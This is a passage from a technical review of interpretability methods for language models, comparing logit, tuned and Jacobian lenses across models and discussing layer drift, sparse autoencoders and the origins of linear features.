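A simple change of coordinates explains the BLOOM and OPT results even less well, because the unembedding does produce recognisable output from the stream. If the original embedding remains a large part of the sum, an unembedding that matches it will keep returning the input token. In GPT-2, the first layer prevents this by making a very large write to the stream. BLOOM's additive stream may be preserving the input, as the simple picture suggests, while the lens fails to show the developing prediction.

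### Other possible causes

Skip connections do not distinguish the cases where the logit lens works from those where it fails. The table lists some other properties that might. The lens results are not strictly comparable because the studies used different tests.

| Model | Same matrix for input and output | Normalisation | Parameters | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Yes | Before sublayers | 0.1–1.5 billion | Sensible guesses, often by the middle |
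| Pythia | No | Before sublayers | Up to 12 billion | Readable from about two-thirds depth |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Before sublayers | 8 billion | Readable from about two-thirds depth |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Yes | Before sublayers | 2.7 billion | Nothing interpretable before layer 21 |
| BLOOM 560M | Yes | Before sublayers | 0.56 billion | Often the input token |
| OPT-125M | Yes | Before sublayers | 0.125 billion | Often the input token |
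| BERT-base | Yes | After each addition | 0.11 billion | Input token, as its task requires |
| BERT-large | Yes | After each addition | 0.34 billion | Input token, but much less often |

Using one matrix for input and output, known as tying, is neither necessary nor sufficient for the logit lens to work well. Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B are readable without tying, and GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M are hard to read even though they use it. Tying could explain why GPT-2 is readable, because it lets the stream start in a format that the unembedding can read. But tying doesn't guarantee that the unembedding can decode a plain embedding. In the smallest GPT-Neo, all the embeddings share a large component, so multiplying any of them by the unembedding favours whichever token has the longest vector.

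Weight tying may even make early layers harder to decode. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared tied and untied versions of the one-billion-parameter model OLMo. After fitting the best linear map between the matrices, they found that the tied matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied model's output matrix and 0.525 with its input matrix. The output side supplied about 70% of the training signal to the shared matrix over the first 1,000 steps, which helps explain why it resembles an output matrix. With a tuned lens, the input layer's prediction was about 9.2 bits from the final prediction in the tied model and 7.0 bits in the untied one, and the tied model's gap stayed wider through the early layers.

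These figures come from one training run per model, and the two runs used different versions of the dataset. A tuned lens applies a trained affine map to each layer's activations before decoding them, so the wider gap means that these maps recovered the tied model's prediction less well. It doesn't show that the tied model's layers use less similar coordinates.

In the untied OLMo, a token's input and output vectors were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of only 0.012 before any alignment. Skip connections run all the way from the input matrix to the output matrix, but they don't make the two similar. There is little reason to expect similarity, because the input vector represents the token that is present and the output vector represents the token that should come next.

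Among the next-word models in the table, all those on which the logit lens failed are tied, and GPT-2 is the only tied model on which it worked. The closest comparison is between Pythia and GPT-Neo, because Pythia builds on GPT-Neo's architecture and both families were trained on the Pile. Pythia, which is untied, is more readable, but the two families also encode position differently, so tying may not be the reason. The question matters less for the largest models, many of which no longer use tying. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 use tying, while DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B do not.

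The placement of normalisation does not predict whether the logit lens works either. GPT-2, where it works, and the three models where it fails are all pre-norm, while the post-norm BERT-base is readable on its own task. Belrose and colleagues left the post-norm OPT-350M out of their tests because they designed the tuned lens mainly for pre-norm models, so their results don't include a post-norm model that predicts the next word.

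Model size doesn't explain where the lens works either. OPT-125M is about as large as the smallest GPT-2. The smaller BERT model was easier to read, but some large ALBERT models were also readable. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* found that the depth at which the lens starts to work varies between families but is consistent within each one. This suggests that a family's shared design and training matter more than parameter count.

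Weight decay was nostalgebraist's second reason for expecting gradual changes. The published training settings of OPT and BLOOM both include a weight decay of 0.1, so weight decay does not guarantee a readable stream. It could still help, but testing that would require models that differ only in weight decay, and those in the table differ in many other ways.

The last candidate is the stream's outlier dimensions. If they appear only at some depths, the final normalisation and unembedding may wrongly decode layers whose outliers differ from the last layer's. In Pythia 12B, two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the variation in the stream. When Belrose and colleagues removed them from the comparison, the pattern of variation still changed steadily with depth, so outliers were only part of the difference between layers.

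GPT-2 also has outliers, as *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* notes, but the plain lens still works on it. The final normalisation can partly compensate for outliers because its learned scale can shrink particular coordinates. In Gemma 4, according to *an exploration of the j lens*, this scale shrinks some directions about 30 times more than others. Such an uneven scale suits the last layer, but it could distort the reading of a middle layer where those coordinates behave differently.

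None of these properties sorts the models alone. Some combination might, but with eight models and at least five properties, many combinations would fit.

### Current models

The lens gives readable results on many newer models, mostly in their later layers. The 2026 study *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* tested GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models of up to 14 billion parameters. The task was to complete short stories about families, for instance by working out from a chain of relations that Juan is Kenneth's "grandson". At each layer, the researchers added up the probability that the lens gave to the 14 possible answers, all of them family words. This total was very high in every model from about two-thirds of the way up. It became high earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models, while in Pythia it rose and fell along the way.

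This is good evidence that late layers are close to the output format, but the measure is lenient. It shows that the model has narrowed the answer to a family relation, though the top word may still be the wrong one.

Early layers are much less readable, even in models where the logit lens has a good reputation. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and sorted the top token at each layer by how common it is in English Wikipedia. In the early layers, the top token was usually outside the 1,000 most common. Nearly the whole vocabulary falls outside that 1,000, so this is what one would expect if the lens were picking tokens almost at random.

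The tuned lens instead returned very common words in the early layers, which are sensible predictions before the model has processed much context. Gupta and colleagues suspected that training might bias the tuned lens towards common words, so they retrained it with the influence of the word "the" cut to a thousandth. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers. The common words therefore seem to reflect something in the residual stream that the logit lens does not show.

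Researchers have adapted their use of the lens accordingly. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the lens's output as highly informative in the final third of a network and often gibberish near the start. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, uses the lens only on the last ten layers and takes its output to show what can be decoded, not what causes the model's behaviour.

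Despite the logit lens's early failures, researchers still use it on larger and more recent models, but they now often limit it to late layers or check it against a second tool. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) applies it at five depths to reasoning models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. *Silent Dissent* (2026) runs it alongside the Jacobian lens on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, leaving out the last layer because the two lenses are identical there. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports a replication of that paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, including that both lenses can find intermediate results and that the Jacobian lens does better.

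### What a readable result shows

A clear logit lens reading from the middle of a network shows that the unembedding can extract a token from the residual stream at that point. *PatchLens* (2026) notes in its guidance for non-experts that the lens does not show what the model will output or what it uses internally. Later layers may overwrite the top token, and information those layers use may never appear among the top-ranked tokens.

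In the family stories, later layers sometimes overwrote the right answer. On the hardest stories, which required ten steps, the lens gave the right answer up to 50% of the time at intermediate layers of Phi-4-Reasoning, but only 10% of the time at the final layer, where the top token was often a blank made of underscores. The researchers suspect that the plain prompts did not match the format the model had learned. The lens treats the contributions of later layers as zero, but here they were large enough to change Phi-4-Reasoning's answers and, in almost all the models, to lower the total probability of the family words.

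Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out whether it uses what the lens reads. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, intervened on small looped transformers, which run the same few layers repeatedly. The models were trained to start from one entity and follow a chain of relations to another. In one model, the lens returned the correct intermediate entity after each pass at the position where the model gives its answer, even on chains longer than any in training. The researchers then replaced the vector at that position with one from a different problem. The model applied the next relation from the original problem to the entity from the other problem, which is strong evidence that the next step uses the entity the lens had read.

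A second experiment showed that a vector can encode a relation without later steps being able to use it. Liang and colleagues took the vector for a relation the model was about to apply and replaced it with the vector from the same position two passes later, after the model had used that relation. The relation in the input was unchanged, but the model took the correct step only 9.4% of the time. Adding the average difference between the "unused" and "used" vectors restored accuracy to 93.8%, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect. The stream therefore held a marker of whether the relation was still to be applied, which a readout that only identified the relation would miss.

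## What tuned and Jacobian lenses show about drift between layers

When the logit lens fails on a middle layer, that layer may hold its content in different coordinates, or the lens may simply be missing a constant that later layers usually add. The tuned lens corrects for both. Belrose and colleagues define it as

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Each layer $\ell$ has its own "translator", which consists of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$. The matrix can rotate, stretch or mix the layer's coordinates before the model's own normalisation and unembedding decode them. The vector represents the average contribution of the later layers.

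### Training and performance

To train a translator, Belrose and colleagues freeze the model and minimise the average KL divergence $D(p\,\|\,q_\ell)$ between the model's final distribution $p$ and the lens's distribution $q_\ell$. Every translator starts with $A_\ell = I$, so training changes coordinates only if doing so lowers this divergence. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and eight GPUs can train all of a model's translators in under an hour. Training a separate unembedding for each layer took much longer and often gave worse predictions. Sharing one unembedding also makes the translators easier to interpret, because $A_\ell$ then describes how a layer's format differs from the output format.

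The tuned lens had lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss) than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. It also worked on GPT-Neo and BLOOM, where the logit lens hardly worked, and it was much less biased than the logit lens on GPT-Neo 2.7B.

Another comparison used the layer at which a lens's top prediction stops changing, which should be later for examples the model learns late in training. In Pythia 12B, the correlation between this layer and how late an example was learned was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on 8 of 11 multiple-choice tasks. On the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens.

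### What a repaired reading means

Leaving normalisation aside, the tuned lens gives token $t$ the score

$$u_t\cdot(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell) = (A_\ell^\top u_t)\cdot h_\ell + u_t\cdot b_\ell.$$

The logit lens reads the token along $u_t$, and the tuned lens reads it along $A_\ell^\top u_t$. The tuned lens is therefore a set of linear probes, one for each token, that share the matrix $A_\ell$. If a layer becomes readable only with an $A_\ell$ that changes the coordinates, its content is linearly decodable, but the logit lens can't read it because it isn't in the output's coordinates.

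The toy vocabulary, with $(2,1)$ for "cat" and $(1,2)$ for "dog", shows why a constant cannot replace a matrix. Suppose a middle layer stores the two coordinates in reverse order, so that $(1,3)$ should give "cat" and $(3,1)$ should give "dog". The logit lens gets both wrong. A constant that favours "cat" enough to fix the first reading makes the second worse, but a matrix that swaps the coordinates fixes both.

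A trained translator has both a matrix and a constant, $b_\ell$, so a better prediction does not show which was responsible. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues separated the effects of the two for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's token directions had a cosine of about 0.9 with those of the logit lens. When they removed $b_\ell$, the two lenses gave almost the same distributions. The tuned lens's advantage at these depths came from the constant alone, which means that its output depended little on its input. This fits the earlier finding by Gupta and colleagues that the tuned lens returns very common words in early layers.

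So the tuned lens's success in early layers is not evidence that those layers already contain predictions in different coordinates. A near-identity $A_\ell$ doesn't show that the coordinates are shared either, because the logit lens extracts nothing meaningful from those layers. A better reading can be evidence of different coordinates only where the matrix produces the improvement and the result depends on the layer's content.

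### Drift and moving a map between layers

Belrose and colleagues measured drift partly through covariance matrices, which record the directions in which a layer's vectors vary and by how much. For layers with covariance matrices $C$ and $C'$, they computed

$$\frac{\langle C, C'\rangle}{\lVert C\rVert\,\lVert C'\rVert},$$

which is the cosine between the two matrices when each is written out as one long vector. This is the measure behind the steady change across Pythia 12B's layers described earlier. The covariance also often changed sharply at the last layer, whose format the logit lens assumes for every layer. But, as with the rotations in SliceGPT, new content alone can change this measure, so it is only indirect evidence that concepts change direction.

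A more direct test is to use one layer's translator on another layer. If the relevant directions stay the same, the translator should still work. Belrose and colleagues define the transfer penalty as how much a translator's loss rises when it is used on a layer other than its own. In Pythia 12B, the penalties were low overall, especially between nearby layers. They tended to be higher between layers with less similar covariances (the rank correlation between similarity and penalty was −0.78).

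The clearest boundary in the transfer results is between layers with and without the outlier dimensions. Translators trained on layer 5 or later, where the outliers are present, had higher penalties when applied to earlier layers than translators trained on earlier layers had when applied to later ones. The results do not identify a distance at which a translator stops working.

Low penalties suggest that neighbouring layers use similar coordinates, but low penalties between distant layers are harder to interpret. Part of a translator's success comes from its constant, which may suit many layers. A translator moved to a later layer also receives a vector with more information about the next token, which can offset the damage from mismatched coordinates. Individual concepts may drift faster than the penalties suggest. In the risk-taking study described earlier, steering directions measured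 eight layers apart were hardly more similar than expected by chance.

Fine-tuning seems to change the coordinates very little. Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. Their KL divergence on general text was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of translators trained on Vicuna itself, and there was no significant difference on chat data.

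### Whether the map adds knowledge of its own

A common objection to probes is that a fitted map can learn the task itself and so find "information" that the model never uses. The tuned lens partly guards against this by training its translators to match the model's own output rather than the correct next word, so learning facts that the output doesn't reflect would not lower their training loss. But a translator could still use cues in the vector that later layers ignore.

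Belrose and colleagues tested this by looking for the directions that matter most to the lens. They erased a direction $v$ by setting each vector's component along $v$ to its average value, and measured the resulting change in the lens's output:

$$\sigma(v) = \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(\text{lens}(h)\,\|\,\text{lens}(h\text{ with }v\text{ erased})\big)\big].$$

They found the direction with the largest $\sigma$, then the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on. Then they erased the same directions in the model and measured the change in its final output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction was important to the lens but unimportant to the model.

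A direction could influence both the lens and the model but push their predictions towards different words. In a second test on Pythia 160M, the researchers took the ten most influential directions, replaced a vector's components along them with those from another text, and compared how the lens's and the model's predictions changed. The changes agreed more closely in later layers, and somewhat more closely for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

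Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens and the logit lens to find MLP neurons that promote toxic words, then switched those neurons off. In OPT-125M, switching off the top 20 neurons cut the share of toxic outputs from 50% to 39% with the tuned lens and to 43% with the logit lens. In four other models, there was no significant reduction.

The two causal tests are a good answer to the worry that the tuned lens relies on information irrelevant to the model, but they don't show that the model has already reached the prediction that the lens displays. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a question whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying Mars. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", and only then "red". The researchers suspect that the tuned lens uses early cues about what type of word the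 answer will be, and returns the most likely word of that type. If so, its output is based on real information in the vector but bypasses the model's intermediate steps.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to avoid this problem. Nobody trains it to match the output. For each layer, they compute the average effect of a small change in that layer's vector on the final stream:

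$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{N,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

Here $t$ is the position of the vector and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The average covers these positions in 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. Even ten sequences were enough for the J-lens to find intermediate steps more reliably than the other two lenses.

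The derivative on a single prompt would partly reflect how the model has to use a concept in that prompt. Averaging over many prompts keeps the effects that recur across contexts, which the researchers interpret as the model's general disposition to say a word. They include later positions because a model may work out a concept at one token and use it several tokens later.

The skip connections contribute to this average through the identity term that the chain rule gives when $t' = t$. If the later layers added nothing, $J_\ell$ would be a multiple of the identity and the J-lens would give the same readings as the logit lens. When $t'$ is later than $t$, there is no identity term, because skip connections don't carry vectors between positions. Effects on later positions have to pass through attention.

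None of the three lenses is best at everything. The tuned lens was the best predictor of Claude Sonnet 4.5's next token at every depth. The J-lens was the worst through most of the network, behind even the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues also tested the lenses on six sets of prompts, where each prompt had a known intermediate concept that was neither in the prompt nor the next word. The J-lens found this concept most reliably on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions and large on four of the other sets, including poetry and multilingual prompts. The tuned lens came last overall and almost never found the concept on the poetry prompts.

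The J-lens can show a model's answer at earlier layers than the logit lens. In a small reproduction on Gemma-3-4B, an open model with 34 layers, Hugging Face's article used the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top word from layer 22 to layer 24, while "spider" appeared with the logit lens only after layer 26. The gap can be much larger at other positions. *MicroLens* asked the same model's chat version for the capital of the state containing a given city. At the city's token, the state was among the top five words from a median of layer 7 with the J-lens and layer 22 with the logit lens.

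### The unreadable early layers

In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, neither lens gives meaningful words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these layers may hold content the J-lens cannot resolve, since its average derivative summarises all the layers above, or that they may not yet hold anything the model could put into words. The J-lens directions are less informative at these depths because the directions for different tokens are concentrated in a small part of the space.

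One experiment looked for a change at this boundary without using a lens. The researchers replaced a country's input embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the stream vector moved smoothly from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This suggests processing changes around the depth where the J-lens becomes readable, but it doesn't show that earlier layers lack linearly decodable content.

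The boundary also depends on the word. In Gemma-3-4B, the J-lens ranked a country first or second at the country's own token from layer 1, but words from antonym and translation tasks ranked about 200th at layer 4. Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank worse, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.71 on the two tasks. *MicroLens* attributes this to averaging, because a word with many meanings has a less consistent effect across contexts. A failed J-lens reading therefore doesn't prove that the word is missing. Copying the whole vector for another word into the prompt made the model give the new word's antonym or translation 80–88% of the time, while swaps along J-lens directions worked at most 1% of the time.

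### Changing the model along lens directions

For a token with unembedding vector $u_t$, the J-lens direction at layer $\ell$ is $J_\ell^\top u_t$. If the model computes with these directions, swapping one concept for another along them should change its answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping a vector's coordinates along two J-lens directions and leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "8" when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, but answered "6" after they swapped "spider" for "ant".

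On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. To check whether the direction for "spider" worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8", the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, so the model was using the intermediate concept before it had computed the answer. Erasing J-lens directions on such questions also changed the output about twice as much as erasing the logit lens's or tuned lens's directions for the same words.

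In Gemma-3-4B, the average cosine between the J-lens and logit-lens directions for the same word was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20, 0.51 at layer 27 and 0.79 at layer 33. These figures don't measure drift alone. The J-lens also includes effects on later tokens, so part of the difference would remain even if no concept changed direction. *MicroLens* separated a vector's effect on the prediction at its own token from its effect on later tokens, using two kinds of edit. One pushed the last token's vector towards the name of another capital. The other swapped the country at its own token and left the model to compute the new capital.

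| Edit to a country–capital prompt | Logit-lens direction | J-lens direction |
|---|---|---|
| Push towards another capital: first layer with at least 90% success | 7 | 28 |
| Swap the country: success at layer 20 | 2% | 73% |

The first row is strong evidence for one part of the additivity explanation, that later layers largely preserve a vector added in the output format. Such a vector, added at layer 7, still made the model output the word after 27 more layers. The added vector was as long as the stream vector itself, but random vectors of the same length almost never worked. According to *MicroLens*, the skip connections carried the added vector to the output almost unchanged. The second row shows that the model's own representation of the country doesn't use the output format. Skip connections can therefore preserve a vector in that format without making early layers write in it.

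The successful J-lens swaps also show that a fixed map can find content that the model uses. At a given layer, the same matrix $J_\ell$ applies to every prompt, so any concept it reveals is linearly decodable there in the ordinary sense. The logit lens, which reads the same vector without the matrix, often misses the concept. Middle layers can therefore contain usable, linearly decodable content that is not in the output's coordinates. The tuned lens's early-layer result could not establish this, because that result came from the lens's constant.

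Even a causally tested direction may be readable in places where the model doesn't use it. When a prompt asked Gemma-3-4B for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Texas" was readable at two tokens, the city token and the last token. Swapping the state at the city token gave the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs, compared with at most 8% for the same swap at the last token. On the Dallas prompt, the last-token swap made the model name the new state instead of its capital.

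These lenses also show only part of what is linearly decodable. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a probe for each intermediate concept and approximated its direction with 25 J-lens directions. This approximation accounted for only 10–15% of the probe direction's variance. Swapping along the J-lens component redirected the answer on 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for swapping along the remainder.

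Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, found similarly rich information in three models that answer questions about images. They asked the models whether a particular object was present and trained linear probes on the stream vectors. The probes recovered almost every property of the scene with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours of objects that the question did not mention. The position of the object they asked about was harder to recover. A model can keep all this information in linearly decodable form without using it for its answer, and a lens that ranks likely words need not show it.

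### Whether features persist across layers

The lenses show only content that connects to words. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* allows a broader test because it trains a single sparse autoencoder on the vectors from all layers. If a concept keeps its direction and stays in the stream, the same feature should switch on at one layer and remain active at later ones.

For each feature and token, the study treated the feature's activity as a distribution over layers and computed its variance. If a feature is active only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another, and equally strongly, the variance is zero for each token but 9 for the two together. Across the models, the variance was about 100 times as large for many tokens pooled together as for a single token. On any one token, then, a feature's activity was concentrated in a few layers, but those layers often differed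 between tokens.

We would not expect this if layers simply wrote features and left them in place. Drift is one possible explanation, since a concept whose direction changes between layers would activate a different feature at the next layer. To test this, the researchers used Belrose and colleagues' tuned-lens translators to bring each layer's vectors closer to the final format before the autoencoder read them. Doing so did not clearly make the features active at more layers.

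That result counts against drift as the whole explanation, but the test has limits. Tuned-lens translators align the content that predicts the next token and need not align anything else. Their matrices may also have little effect in early layers, as Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The autoencoder could also contribute to the pattern because, in the main experiments, it kept only the 32 most active features for each vector. A feature could therefore remain in the stream but be excluded when later layers added stronger ones. Larger models had more similar vectors at neighbouring layers and more features active at several layers, so the results from small models may understate how much features persist across layers in large ones.

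*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) assumes that much of a later layer's content can be predicted from an earlier one. It fits an affine map between selected layers of Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B, then trains an autoencoder only on what the map fails to predict. The maps explained a large share of the later layer's variance. In Gemma, this share fell as the gap between layers grew from four to six to eight. Autoencoders trained on the full vectors used some of their capacity on duplicates. In Pythia, at the setting with the largest difference, the average cosine between a learned direction and its closest match was 0.222 for these autoencoders and 0.189 for those trained on the unpredicted part.

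Poduval and colleagues then replaced the vectors at four Pythia layers with reconstructions, each computed from the intact model's vectors. The new method gave a loss of 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the intact model. Ordinary autoencoders gave a higher loss than the new method, even though they reconstructed more of the variance. The part that a fixed map carries from layer to layer therefore includes much of what the model needs for its predictions. Like Razzhigaev and colleagues' linearity score, this result is evidence that the relationship between layers is largely linear, but it doesn't show that the layers share coordinates.

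## Linear features in networks without skip connections

The Jacobian lens finds concepts in middle layers that the model uses and that can be decoded linearly, even though they are not in the output's coordinates. Shared coordinates therefore can't explain why these concepts are linear. Skip connections might still produce linear features in some other way, which we can check by looking at networks without skip connections. The oldest examples of linear features in such networks are word vectors, which predate both the ResNet and the transformer.

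### Word vectors

The skip-gram model learns a vector for each word by predicting which other words appear near it. As *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) explains, every word has an input vector $w$ and an output vector $c$, both initialized randomly. The score for word $j$ appearing near word $i$ is the inner product $w_i\cdot c_j$. There are no layers between the two vectors for a skip connection to bypass.

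Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, trained skip-gram models on a billion words of news and tested them on analogies. To complete "Germany is to Berlin as France is to ...", they subtracted the vector for "Germany" from the vector for "Berlin", added the vector for "France", and found the word, other than those three, whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. This gives "Paris" if the vector from country to capital is about the same for both countries. They also cited similar results from highly nonlinear recurrent networks, which suggests that such regularities don't arise only because skip-gram is linear.

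How well this works depends on the relation. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, another set of word vectors trained on co-occurrence, had 75% accuracy on one set of analogies but less than 30% on a larger set.

A short derivation shows where constant offsets can come from. In 2014, Levy and Goldberg described skip-gram training as an implicit factorisation of a matrix of co-occurrence statistics. If the fit is perfect, then apart from a constant,

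$$w_i\cdot c_j = \log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)P(j)} = \log\frac{P(j\mid i)}{P(j)}.$$

This quantity, the pointwise mutual information (PMI), is positive when two words appear together more often than chance would predict. Subtracting the equation for "queen" from the one for "king" gives

$$(w_{\text{king}} - w_{\text{queen}})\cdot c_j = \log\frac{P(j\mid\text{king})}{P(j\mid\text{queen})}.$$

Suppose every neighbouring word $j$ favours "man" over "woman" by the same ratio as it favours "king" over "queen". Then the vector differences "man" − "woman" and "king" − "queen" have the same inner product with every output vector. If the output vectors span the space, the two differences are equal.

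*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of argument to concepts with many values. In ordinary text, how often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so each row of the months' PMI table is the previous row shifted by one place. The main patterns of variation in such a table are sine and cosine waves over the year, and using the two slowest waves as coordinates places the months on a circle. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve, and a linear probe can recover the year by combining several waves.

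Word vectors trained on Wikipedia matched these predictions. The months still formed a circle even when Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another, because seasonal words such as "ski" still indicate the time of year. The same shapes appeared in large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) generalises the proof to other symmetries and uses it to explain why language models arrange celestial objects on a sphere.

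The statistics of text alone can therefore produce constant offsets, linearly decodable quantities and circles. Word-vector models show that linear features don't need skip connections. But these models assign each word one fixed vector, so they don't show that linear features would survive many nonlinear layers.

### Image classifiers and toy autoencoders

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's activations in deep image-classification networks to predict the image's class. They tested ResNet-50, which has skip connections, and Inception v3, which does not. The classes became steadily easier to separate linearly with depth. The paper calls this an indirect consequence of the last layer, which can classify images correctly only if the classes are linearly separable there. The probes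 show that a linear map can decode the class from the activations, but not whether the network uses that information.

Research on InceptionV1, an earlier network in the same family that also lacks skip connections, comes closer to showing that the network uses its features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) recount in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that Olah and colleagues found features in it that detect lines, which later features combine to detect curves. That work treated individual neurons as its units, and a feature with its own neuron is a special kind of direction that lies along one of the network's axes.

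Toy autoencoders, a third kind of example, are weaker evidence than they may appear. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Elhage and others, studied small networks that compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. The compressed vector is a matrix times the input, so every feature the network keeps has a direction by construction. Training determines only which features to keep and how to arrange their directions.

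For example, a network can represent five features in two dimensions by giving them directions of length 1, spaced 72° apart. If only the first feature is present, the inner products with the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and applying a ReLU leaves only the first. But if the first and third features are both present, the same steps leave only the second feature, which is absent. Such a network can store more features than it has dimensions, but only if few of them are present at once.

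| System | Linear structure | Does the network use it? | One neuron per feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram and GloVe | Constant offsets for some relations | The analogies don't test this | The analogies don't test this |
| Inception v3 | Image class, more separable with depth | The probes don't test this | The probes don't test this |
| InceptionV1 | Line and curve detectors | Later features combine earlier ones | Researchers studied single neurons |
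| Toy autoencoder | All stored features, by construction | Yes, to reconstruct the input | Impossible if features outnumber dimensions |

These systems are linear in different senses, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) warns against merging them. An offset between two words is a displacement, while a probe is a way of measuring. Doubling the first coordinate of every vector in a space changes the displacement $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 1)$, but a probe with weights $(1, 1)$ must change to $(0.5, 1)$ to give the same readings. Finding one kind of direction therefore doesn't automatically provide the other.

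### Linearity from the training objective

Most of these examples leave open why training would favour linear features. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, derive them from the way models learn to predict the next token. Their model has a vector $f(x)$ for each context and a vector $g(y)$ for each token, and the probability of $y$ after $x$ is the softmax of $f(x)\cdot g(y)$. The sum in the denominator of the softmax cancels when we compare two tokens:

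$$\log\frac{P(y_1\mid x)}{P(y_0\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y_1) - g(y_0)\big).$$

In a transformer, $f(x)$ is the normalised final stream vector and $g(y)$ is a row of the unembedding. In the toy vocabulary from earlier, "cat" is $(2, 1)$ and "dog" is $(1, 2)$, so their difference is $(1, -1)$. A context vector of $(3, 1)$ gives a log-odds of 2, which makes "cat" about 7.4 times as likely as "dog". Adding $(1, 0)$ to the context vector raises the log-odds by 1, whatever the vector was. At this one point in the network, the softmax directly implies both a direction that measures a concept and a vector that changes it.

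The next step is to show that different word pairs share a direction. Jiang and colleagues assume that each token is a combination of yes-or-no concepts, so that "king" and "queen" differ only in gender. If gender is independent of the other concepts, then any context that leaves gender open should give the same odds for "king" against "queen" as for "man" against "woman". The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" then has the same inner product with every such context vector as the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman". The two differences must therefore agree in the subspace that these context vectors span, as in the derivation for word vectors.

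Contexts that do settle the gender require a different argument. The wrong token should then have a probability near zero, which pushes the inner products towards infinity. Take one context that makes the token male and another that makes it female, and hold their vectors $f_1$ and $f_0$ fixed. Each pair's difference $\Delta$ then has the loss

$$e^{-\Delta\cdot f_1} + e^{\Delta\cdot f_0}.$$

The loss has no minimum at any finite $\Delta$, but as gradient descent makes $\Delta$ longer, the direction of $\Delta$ converges to the one that separates the two contexts by the widest margin. That direction depends only on $f_1$ and $f_0$, so every pair ends up with the same one. If gradient descent also trains the context vectors, their difference converges to this direction too under certain starting conditions.

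None of these steps involves a skip connection or a layer. In the simulations, every context and every combination of concepts had its own freely adjustable vector, so the set-up didn't impose linear features as the toy autoencoder did. With three to seven concepts and randomly generated probabilities, the vectors for a given concept had average cosine similarities between 0.971 and 0.997. Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure is "not specific to the choice of model architecture".

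The theory has less support in real models. In LLaMA-2-7B, the average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same text had a higher cosine similarity to the matching difference between token vectors than to unrelated differences, but the similarities were lower than in the simulations. The result about gradient descent concerns a simplified part of the training problem, and real concepts are often neither binary nor independent.

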